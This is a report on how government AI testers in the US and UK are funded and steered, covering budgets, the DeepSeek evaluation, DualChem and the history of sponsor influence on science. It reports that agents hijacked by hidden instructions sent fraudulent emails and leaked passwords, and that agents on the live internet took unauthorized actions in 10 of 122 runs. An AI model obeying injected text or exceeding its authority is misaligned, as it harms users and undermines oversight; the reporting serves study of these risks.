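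Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million per financial year. The government's 2025 spending plans gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That averages £80 million a year over the three years of day-to-day budgets in those plans, or £60 million a year over the four years of investment budgets, so the institute's figure falls between the two.

At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million.

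| CAISSI's yearly money | What the figure includes | UK AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The amount Congress set aside | 8.6 |
| $11 million | NIST's base for planning 2027 | 7.8 |
| $15 million | The amount Congress set aside, plus half the loan | 5.7 |

"One-eighth" fairly describes CAISSI's regular funding, and Transformer's figure of "almost six times" is fair once the loan is included. Neither figure includes the Energy Department's separate payments to its laboratories for nuclear, chemical and biological tests, so the United States spends more on testing AI than CAISSI's budget suggests. The figures also leave out the British institute's priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

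The White House wants to increase CAISSI's funding in 2027. The budget submission proposes $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from the same agency, gives $28 million. The difference is probably due to inflation. The submission measures the increase from a 2027 base that already includes about $0.9 million for rising costs, while the slides appear to measure it from the unadjusted 2026 figure. With either amount, the British institute would still have about three times as much.

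The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in cyberattacks. The senior scientific posts would pay about $144,000 to $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector, and he hopes to attract them for limited "tours of duty".

NIST's target is for the centre to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if it receives the funding increase, rising to 12 a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 if it does not. The number of reports is a crude measure of an evaluator's work, since a report on a minor model counts as much as one that prevents a disaster. But the target commits the agency to publishing, and that commitment is harder to reconcile with the halt that the Associated Press describes.

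### Tests by agreement

In May 2026, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these gave it access to unreleased models from five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta was not among the five.

Under the agreements, the centre can test models before and after release, carry out research with the developers and tell them what it finds. NIST says this drives "voluntary product improvements". A company can therefore learn of a serious flaw and release the model anyway. It could also stop giving the centre new models, though it would risk antagonising a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports.

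The centre's count of more than 40 evaluations by May is hard to interpret because testing one model for two dangers might count as two evaluations, and most of the results are not public. DSIT (2026) reports that the British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Since one total counts evaluations and the other counts models, comparing them gives little indication of which institute did more.

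| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Cabinet Office, formerly DSIT |
| Law defining its duties | None yet | None |
| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Voluntary agreements with the major developers |
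| Stated amount of testing | More than 40 evaluations | More than 30 models |
| Published work | Some model evaluations, and guidance on testing | Model evaluations, a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and Inspect, free software for running tests |

Transformer also looked at the safety documents that companies publish with their models. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none from CAISSI, the American centre. Part of the difference may be that CAISSI reports its findings privately. Still, these documents are among the few places where outsiders can see a government tester's work change a product.

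### CAISSI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI can test a model whose weights are public without the developer's agreement. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering general ability, cost, security and political content.

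The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, which challenged the idea that DeepSeek was cheap.

The biggest gaps were in security. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they read. In the simulations, agents hijacked this way sent fraudulent emails and gave away users' passwords.

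The hijacking result is probably the most useful to a business, because it describes what could happen to an honest user who installs the model. The 94% figure is less informative about determined attackers, who can retrain a model with public weights until its safeguards are gone. Even a score of 8% would not have stopped them for long. The ratio of 12 is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 1.2% is a much smaller problem than a rise from 5% to 60%.

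The cost comparison has far more to do with the centre's job of promoting American AI than with its job of assessing danger. That does not make it wrong, and sceptics can check the published numbers. But the choice of what to compare and which results to put first suited a government that wanted buyers to avoid Chinese models. CAISI's best-known public evaluations, of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, both concern Chinese models, and the public knows far less about its tests of unreleased American ones.

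### What DualChem measures

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, is a more technical product of the centre's outside partnerships. They announced their agreement in February 2025 and released the benchmark on 28 October 2026. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin.

Experts chose the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and making substances, and many have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale's example is a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process could make something good or bad. In a trial of roughly 30 frontier models, a typical model scored about 50% and the best scored 67%.

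With 600 questions, each score has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, so the gap between a typical model and the best ones on these questions is too large to be explained by sampling error. It is much less clear what the gap means for someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

To measure uplift, Scale would need to know how well a novice does with the model and without it, and DualChem provides neither result. Suppose a model answers 67% of the questions correctly and a novice copies its answers. With the same model score, the gain is seven points if the novice could have scored 60% using a search engine and a textbook, but 57 points if the novice could have scored only 10% without the model. These gains are also on a written test, and answering questions correctly is still some way from making anything.

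CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists what an evaluator would need to add: who the attacker is, what that person can already do, which bottleneck the model removes, and how much this changes the speed, scale or reliability of an attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warned NIST that people easily read too much into a model's ability to produce a particular output. *SciHazard* (2026) introduces a rival benchmark that covers 12 disciplines and tries to get closer to real misuse. The paper says that earlier benchmarks mostly test recall of facts, and that automatic marking often misjudges how dangerous an answer is.

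Scale has taken part in a biology study that did have a comparison group. Novices worked on complex biosecurity tasks, some with AI and some with only internet search. According to Scale AI, those with AI consistently did better than the search group and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. All the tasks were done on a computer. The trials with novices in physical laboratories, at Los Alamos and around Boston, found no clear effect. If both results hold up, AI helps novices much more with knowing what to do than with doing it, and written benchmarks like DualChem will tend to overstate the danger.

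DualChem's most interesting result is that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Answering is often right, because most people who ask how to synthesise a protein are students or scientists. A developer could act on the refusal result without knowing anything about uplift.

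Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this prevents outside chemists from judging whether the questions are good. Scale also has a commercial interest. Its executive told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" for any field the government cares about.

### Agents on the live internet

UK AISI's agent tests in the summer of 2026 relate more directly to loss of control. The institute gave AI agents access to the live internet and recorded what they did. Agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

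That is 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the true rate would be about 4% to 15%. The 10 runs are a better basis for a rate than the 19 actions, because an agent that has overstepped once may well do so again while pursuing the same plan.

Counting these actions takes some care. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. An evaluator has to check every step. Someone must also decide what the agent had permission to do, which a few lines of instructions rarely make clear.

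The result matters because the institute deliberately looked for this behaviour, whereas OpenAI discovered it at Hugging Face by accident. It is evidence that current agents sometimes exceed their authority, but not that they would resist correction. The count also doesn't separate trivial unsanctioned actions from dangerous ones, and no one can apply the 8% to ordinary use without knowing how closely ordinary tasks resemble those in the test. Still, a rate that high would be alarming in a system that works unattended thousands of times a day. At 8%, a company running 1,000 such tasks would expect about 80 to involve at least one unsanctioned action.

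### Buying research from outsiders

Governments also pay universities, non-profits and companies for research that their own institutes don't have the staff to do. Researchers usually propose the project when applying for a grant, whereas in a contract the government specifies what it wants delivered. Some grant programmes combine public and private money.

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, which offered computing time. The institute published a list of research problems, and applicants could ask for £50,000 to £1 million.

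The institute received more than 800 applications and announced 60 projects in February 2026, so roughly one application in 14 succeeded. By then Microsoft had also joined and the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI had promised £5.6 million of this, about a fifth of the money for research into a problem that its own products pose. It is too early to judge the results.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. Of the $20 million available, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. NSF asked for systems with safety properties that researchers could demonstrate by mathematics or experiment, and it required applicants to consider the whole system, including its behaviour in unforeseen conditions. Outside scientists reviewed the proposals, as they do for most NSF grants.

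The first awards totalled $10.9 million. One went to a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to study how a model can recognise data unlike anything in its training. A programme like this produces papers and methods. Officials can't use it to determine whether a model due out next month is safe to release, but evaluators may depend on its methods five years later.

UK AISI also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, which the UK government announced in March 2025 with £5 million for work on problems such as misuse and the failure of critical systems. According to SC Media UK, researchers and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for up to £200,000 per project. The fund would cover 25 projects at that maximum.

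The other large public programmes follow quite different ideas of what the problem is.

- **Safeguarded AI** is a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its researchers want to check AI systems with mathematical proof. People would write a model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and state what must never happen in it. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid along with a proof that it obeys the rule, and a simpler program would check the proof before anyone used it. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the grid, so the approach suits engineering much better than open-ended conversation.
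- **DARPA**, the Pentagon's research agency, pays for red teams to attack AI systems meant for the battlefield in a programme called SABER. In another, AIQ, it looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. Its concern is whether soldiers can rely on AI while an enemy tries to sabotage it.
- **The European Commission** issued a tender worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical help with enforcing the EU's AI Act. Separate parts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, and cyberattacks. As a regulator, the Commission needs tests that would stand up in a dispute with a company, so it has a good reason to prefer contracts.

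ARIA has much more money than any of the institutes. Its initial budget was £800 million over five years, and the government has since promised it at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). Most of that money is for work unrelated to AI safety.

The independence of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came into question in 2026, when its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep both jobs. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to resolve by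 recusing Clifford from particular decisions.

Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research began with £8.22 million from the government and invited industry to add more. According to Sims, its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the University of Oxford and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which is part of the Ministry of Defence.

### How other countries organise it

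Dstl is the nearest British equivalent to an American weapons laboratory in this field. Its scientists work with UK AISI to assess what advanced AI can do in sciences with civilian and military uses, according to a ministerial letter from DSIT. Other countries have also connected their institutes to existing public laboratories, mostly civilian ones.

| Country | Who coordinates the work | National laboratory involved |
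|---|---|---|
| Canada | The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024 with C$50 million over five years | Yes: the National Research Council, a civilian government laboratory |
| France | INESIA, a partnership of existing public bodies formed in 2025 | Yes: the measurement laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria |
| Japan | The Japan AI Safety Institute, set up in 2024 inside a government technology agency | Yes: AIST, a national institute for industrial science, as a partner |
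| China | The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes | Partly: the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models and also builds them |

France's arrangement is cheap and quick because INESIA needed no new legal body or building. The drawback is that each member keeps its own priorities. France can draw on staff at LNE who know how to make measurements repeatable, since LNE has long tested products for companies. Canada splits its research between the National Research Council, which works on the government's priorities, and CIFAR, an independent research organisation that funds academics.

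China's association represents the country abroad more than it tests models. The Shanghai laboratory publishes evaluations of dangerous capabilities in Chinese and American models, which is evidence that concern about these risks extends beyond Western governments. But the laboratory also develops its own models, so it has the same conflict of interest as a company that evaluates its own products.

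Australia has also set up an institute, with a much smaller budget of A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million for the first financial year. AAP reports that a senator challenged the minister over how little this was compared with British and Canadian funding. An institute that small can't repeat every test the British institute runs on each new model, but it could check a few of them independently or concentrate on something the larger institutes neglect.

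## What studies of science funding show about sponsors' influence

Governments and companies paid for research long before AI existed, and historians and economists have spent decades studying the effects of that funding. A sponsor can demand false results, but it can also influence research in at least five ways without making any published finding false. Suppose a transport ministry pays for research on road deaths.

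- **Choosing questions:** the ministry asks how drivers behave, so nobody studies the design of the roads.
- **Choosing people:** it hires psychologists, who know more about drivers than about road surfaces.
- **Supplying tools or access:** it opens police files, which record whether a driver was drunk but not how sharp the bend was.
- **Controlling publication:** it releases the report that blames drivers and keeps an embarrassing one for internal use.
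- **Setting the words:** it calls the deaths "accidents", which suggests bad luck, instead of "crashes", which leaves the cause open.

A ministry that funds research on drunk drivers may get an excellent study of them and still not know which bends in the road are dangerous. Measuring the ministry's influence on the research would require knowing what the same researchers would have done with another sponsor's money, which nobody can observe directly.

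### Did military money change physics?

The best-known dispute about sponsors' influence concerns American physics after the Second World War. The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that physicists doing basic research with military money had only "the illusion of autonomy", a phrase that Wang quotes in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995). Forman thought the physicists were mostly serving other people's purposes, although they believed they were getting the armed forces to pay for research that interested them.

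Much of Forman's evidence is quantitative, and the historian Kaiser (2020) reviewed the main figures in a lecture at MIT. American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of it in 1949 and 98% in 1954, although Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. Forman's main case was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. The Office of Naval Research asked for the 1959 conference whose organisers chose the field's name.

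The 98% figure shows who funded physicists, not what they studied. It includes money from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons but also paid for most of the large particle accelerators. Physics Today's *Cold war science* reports that the Office of Naval Research spent half of its research money on nonmilitary work, mostly at universities.

Daniel Kevles gave a different account in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957. But he pointed out that particle physics flourished alongside fields with obvious military uses, such as microelectronics, and he described physics as more diverse as a result. According to Wang, Kevles thought most physicists welcomed this and were not at all unhappy about contributing to national security. His evidence is the growth of these fields and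 physicists' role in government, advising on missiles and other weapons.

Later historians looked more closely at the physicists' own work. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) uses the papers of scientists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, and finds that the same people worked on military devices and fundamental problems at the same time. Physics Today describes Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light interacts with matter, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The two accounts are compatible, because a physicist could study a fundamental question about light and still owe the laser, the salary and the interest in the subject to missile defence.

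Forman and Kevles were partly answering different questions. A scientist who chooses freely among the available projects has some autonomy, even if the sponsor decides which projects are available. Physicists' contentment is also weak evidence against influence, since those who disliked military work could have moved to another field. But Forman's claim that physics was distorted requires some idea of what it would have looked like otherwise, and without the Cold War much of the money might not have existed. Scholars were still exchanging sharp criticism over his claim nearly a quarter of a century after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to the online magazine Berfrois.

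### An accelerator with two justifications

Wang's own case, reconstructed from letters and memoranda, partly supports each side. In April 1957 physicists at Stanford asked three agencies to fund a two-mile linear accelerator that would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. Their proposal offered little justification beyond the accelerator's value to particle physics. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. When President Eisenhower announced in May 1959 that he would ask Congress for $100 million for the accelerator, he presented it as a demonstration of American determination to excel in science.

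The physicists wanted the machine before the president had any use for it, which fits Kevles's account, but he supported it because he wanted an answer to Sputnik, as in Forman's.

The letters also show why the number of sponsors available to a researcher matters. The Stanford group preferred the Office of Naval Research, which tended to give universities more freedom. But the Atomic Energy Commission dominated the field and limited new accelerators to its own national laboratories. It resisted a plan for three agencies to share the cost, then offered to pay the full amount if Stanford accepted tight financial control and the White House issued a national policy on particle physics. Neither Stanford nor the Navy could proceed without the Commission's agreement.

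Scientists also influenced their sponsors. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the group's leaders, became a consultant to the president's science advisory committee, which endorsed the accelerator. He also used his contacts in the agencies to press Stanford's case.

### Oceanography and the national laboratories

Naomi Oreskes sides more with Forman in *Science on a Mission* (2021), a history of oceanography based largely on the archives of American research institutions. The US Navy needed to find enemy submarines and hide its own, so it paid scientists to learn how sound travels through seawater and how the deep ocean moves. In Oreskes's account, they learned a great deal about the ocean as a place to fight but much less about the life in it.

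Secrecy could also affect the science without anyone falsifying data. The Navy classified detailed measurements of the sea floor, so most geologists couldn't see them. Oreskes argues that this held back the theory that new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Military money also led to discoveries that the Navy had not planned. It paid for the submersible *Alvin*, which scientists used in 1977 to explore hot springs on the sea floor, where they found communities of animals.

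Unlike funding totals, letters and memoranda can show why someone dropped a project. But Oreskes has to work from a small number of cases, and it is hard to say how much marine biology a civilian sponsor would have funded instead.

Peter Westwick's *The National Labs* (2003) covers the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories from 1947 to 1974, again from archives. Westwick treats them as a system whose members competed for machines, staff and programmes. Rivalry encouraged each laboratory to specialise, and to look for new subjects when funding for its old ones ran short. Oak Ridge, for instance, expanded into desalination and environmental research. So the laboratories' managers acted on their own ideas as well as on orders.

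A manager who wants a programme approved will propose something the federal government is likely to fund. This kind of influence is hard for historians to find because the sponsor never has to give an instruction.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. It uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for proposals on a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse. Myers looked at how scientists' decisions to apply varied with the money on offer and with how far they would have to move from their earlier work.

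He measured that distance with a program that compares the topics in two documents, *a* and *b*. The appendix to Myers's paper gives the formula:

similarity(a, b) = sum over topics of (weight in a × weight in b)

weight of a topic = λ × √(1/f)

Here f is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ rises with how often the document mentions the topic. If λ is 1 in both documents, a shared topic adds 1/f to the score, so rare topics count for more. Suppose a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and that monkeys appear in 1 document in 10, vaccines in 1 in 20 and the Zika virus in 1 in 50 (these frequencies are invented).

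| Next project | Shared topics | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Another Zika vaccine trial in monkeys | Monkeys, vaccines, Zika | 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 |
| A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys | Monkeys, vaccines | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| A study of monkeys' diets | Monkeys | 10 |

Myers illustrates his result with the same Zika researcher, for whom a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys is a fairly close next project, while a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV is about average for an NIH applicant. The two projects are one standard deviation apart on his scale. Myers estimates that the researcher would want four times as much expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to choose the second over the first. If the dengue project offered a 20% chance of $1 million, the other would have to offer a 20% chance of $4 million or an 80% chance of $1 million.

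Money attracts applicants, but closeness to a scientist's existing work matters far more, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Myers (2019) writes in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would expect about $4 million for a 30% change of direction, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

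These prices may not apply in other fields. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, so someone who works mainly with software could probably switch subjects for less money. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted grants to fill gaps in the agency's research. If scientists had been avoiding those subjects for good reasons, his method could overstate the usual cost of switching.

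Myers also compared applicants who won NIH funding with similar applicants who didn't. Scientists review NIH proposals in groups organised by type of science, but the money comes from institutes organised mostly around diseases, each with its own budget. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances because one institute is short of money. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years.

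### Sponsors choose people who already agree

If persuading a scientist to change subject costs millions, a sensible sponsor looks for someone who already works on the subject it wants studied. The main difficulty in research on funding is that sponsors select people who share their interests, so a correlation between money and topic doesn't show that the money changed what anyone chose to study.

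If 20 out of 100 physicists study microwaves, a navy that wants better radar might fund only those 20. Navy funding would then correlate perfectly with studying microwaves, even though the navy had not changed anyone's subject.

The funding may still change physics. If 20 of 100 physicists are funded to study microwaves and train five students each, the other 80 train one each, and students follow their teachers, then 100 of the 180 new physicists will study microwaves. The share studying microwaves will have risen from 20% to 56% without anyone giving up an idea they valued. Kevles could therefore be right that the original physicists were free and satisfied, and Forman could also be right that the navy remade the field.

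An experiment can remove the selection problem by assigning the terms of a grant at random. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) did this with hypothetical grants in a survey of American academics. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Both longer and larger grants reduced researchers' focus on speed. A sponsor can therefore affect how researchers work without specifying a topic, although academics may act differently with a real grant than they say they would in a survey.

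### Companies that test their own drugs

Medicine has the most evidence on whether sponsored studies favour the sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
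|---|---|---|---|
| Results that favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions that favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 studies without company sponsorship found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be useful.

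Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The company-sponsored studies did about as well on most of them and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A company can run a careful trial and still favour its drug by comparing it with a weak rival, or with a good one at the wrong dose. An inspector who looks only at how the trial was run will miss this bias, because it comes from the choice of comparison.

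Company-sponsored studies may report better results because companies abandon many unpromising drugs early, so the drugs that reach large trials may really be better. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, since a better drug should improve both. This finding is based on only six papers and its confidence interval comes close to 1, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect on results.

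### When the money suddenly changes

A sudden change in funding offers another way to avoid the selection problem, because the same people must respond to different terms. After Sputnik, the number of American physics departments offering PhDs doubled. Kaiser shows that the number of physics PhDs grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all fields combined, then fell more sharply than in any other field. The share of Americans aged 25 to 29 fell during the boom and rose during the slump, so the size of the student-age population cannot explain either trend. Funding was not the only thing that changed, since Sputnik also brought publicity and new jobs.

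In October 1993, after the Cold War had ended, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Wilson Quarterly's *Changed partnership* quotes Senator Dave Durenberger as saying he would have kept funding it if the United States had still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union. Physicists wanted the collider as much as before. One senator's explanation cannot establish why the project was cancelled, since its rising cost also counted against it, but it suggests that physicists and politicians had wanted such machines for different reasons.

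Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), used smaller cuts to make a much tighter comparison. They had records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They identified 61 narrow federal programmes whose budgets fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. A temporary cut is more likely to come from budget politics than a permanent one, which might mean that the field had run out of ideas. They compared about 1,300 researchers who depended on these programmes with 16,700 whose programmes had never had a cut that large.

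| Outcome for researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80% |

The last two effects are large relative to a low base. Only 0.23% of researchers in the data were inventors on a patent in a typical year, so doubling that adds about one inventor for every 430 researchers. The lost publications tended to be more basic and more often cited, and the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. The publication records cover only biomedical journals.

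Two checks support the idea that the cuts caused these changes. The effects came from researchers without recent grants, who most needed new money, and the cuts had no effect on support staff, who don't decide what to study.

The researchers studied lost money and changed sponsors at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. But a shortage of money alone should reduce patents, and patents rose. Babina and colleagues also found that when a company ended up owning a patent, that company had funded the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% if ownership were random. Research contracts with companies gave the sponsor broad rights over the results, while federal grants usually left researchers free to publish or start a business. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the work, compared sponsors more directly and found that researchers with a larger share of federal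 money patented less and were more likely to stay in universities.

All these comparisons depend on knowing who funded the research. If a sponsor mainly contributes access, as when an AI company lends testers an unreleased model, a search of grant records would miss that contribution.

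## How sponsors have steered AI evaluation

AI evaluation is too young for a review of sponsor influence like Cochrane's review of drug trials. The field has few sponsors and most of its results are private, so the evidence of influence consists mainly of officials' and companies' decisions whose dates are known. Nearly all of these decisions have both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

### Three changes of vocabulary

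In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Staff of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, were not invited to the summit, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). A month later, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills partners should bring, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias".

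In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also removed "Safety" from the institute's name. His stated reason was that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" to hold innovators back (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

A less political explanation is that "safety" had become too broad to be useful. People used it for offensive answers and unfair loan decisions as well as for help with bioweapons, so a department interested only in bioweapons had reason to want a narrower word. This explains the new name fairly well, but not the new agreement, in which NIST replaced one concern about the content of a model's answers with another.

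Just after the Paris summit, Britain announced that it was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would focus on crime and national security. They may also have wanted to align with Washington, though the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

The order of 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" is the strangest of the three. President Trump's official reason was that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives a different reason, that he wanted to improve the technology's image when 71% of people in one poll preferred stricter guardrails. His remark to reporters that "the other word is a fake word", reported by Tom's Hardware, fits this second account.

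The order cannot by itself change what anyone tests, because it keeps the existing legal definition of AI and does not alter old documents. But Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's frontier systems. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable models, agencies' duties might no longer apply to simpler software, such as a program that screens benefit claims.

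The new term makes documents harder to find and understand. CAISSI's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* concerns ordinary AI, but a researcher who searches for "artificial intelligence" could miss it, and one who works on superintelligence could easily misread the title.

### What happened to the subjects

If the new names had redirected the work, the published record should look different before and after each change. These are the main examples.

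| Body and period | Models in its public evaluations | Other public work |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both with UK AISI | The TRAINS taskforce |
| CAISI, June 2025 to autumn 2026 | DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 with UK AISI | Statistical methods, monitoring AI after release, agents that cheat in tests |
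| CAISSI, since autumn 2026 | No new one on NIST's lists by late November | Incident practices, and DualChem with Scale AI |
| UK AI Safety Institute, to February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both with the US institute | Inspect, its testing software |
| UK AI Security Institute, since then | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and others | The Alignment Project, and tests of agents on the live internet |

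Britain narrowed the institute's work when it changed the name. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it promised to look at bias and misinformation as well as loss of control, but ministers later disowned the work on bias. Britain remained concerned about extreme risks, and work on loss of control grew. The institute opened the Alignment Project five months after it became a "security" institute, and a year later it was counting unauthorized actions by AI agents on the internet.

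The American record is more mixed. The models in the first row all come from American companies, and those in the second all come from Chinese companies. Loss of control also disappeared from the Commerce Department's list of national-security tests at some point between 2024 and March 2026.

Much of the technical work continued under a new justification. When Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, announced the institute's leaders, she spoke of guidelines to "strengthen our safety and security" and of working with civil society and allies, according to the Commerce Department. After the renaming, staff presented their questions about measurement as a way of, in NIST's words, "advancing AI innovation", but the questions are still about how to tell what an AI system does. NIST also describes its research consortium as focused on "AI innovation and adoption", while the consortium's six task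 groups work on measurement and evaluation.

Work on AI incidents also continued when the terminology changed. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) justify government planning for AI failures by quoting the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The autumn document on incident readiness covers the same subject in "super intelligence" language. Like the Stanford physicists after Sputnik, evaluators seem to have offered the sponsor a new reason for work they already wanted to do.

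This comparison can include only published work, so it would miss a study of unfair lending that a researcher gave up in 2025 or never proposed.

### Why chemistry, and why China

The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, its joint benchmark with Scale AI. According to FedScoop, the company explained that it knew how to build tests, while officials knew more about the range of risks. By that account the choice was sensible, and chemical weapons are a plausible place to start. It is also much easier to write 600 chemistry questions with known answers than 600 questions about whether a system would resist its operators.

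Still, the choice shows how a sponsor's priorities shape what evidence gets collected. NIST tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as chemical weapons. It will be hard to get a danger onto such a list if nobody has demonstrated it, which is difficult to do without a test.

In the AI Action Plan, the sponsor told the centre to study frontier models from China for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate". Members of Congress also pressed for scrutiny of Chinese models. PYMNTS reported in 2025 that senators feared Chinese open models could pass American data to China's military.

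The rival, more practical explanation is that the centre can test open-weight models and publish the results without any company's permission, while most of its findings on unreleased American models are private. Its public reports may therefore poorly reflect how its staff spend their time.

Open weights explain why the centre could publish, but the Action Plan better explains which models it chose. OpenAI has also published the weights of a model, gpt-oss, and the centre used it only for comparison with DeepSeek's models. If open weights were the whole explanation, one would expect a separate report on gpt-oss.

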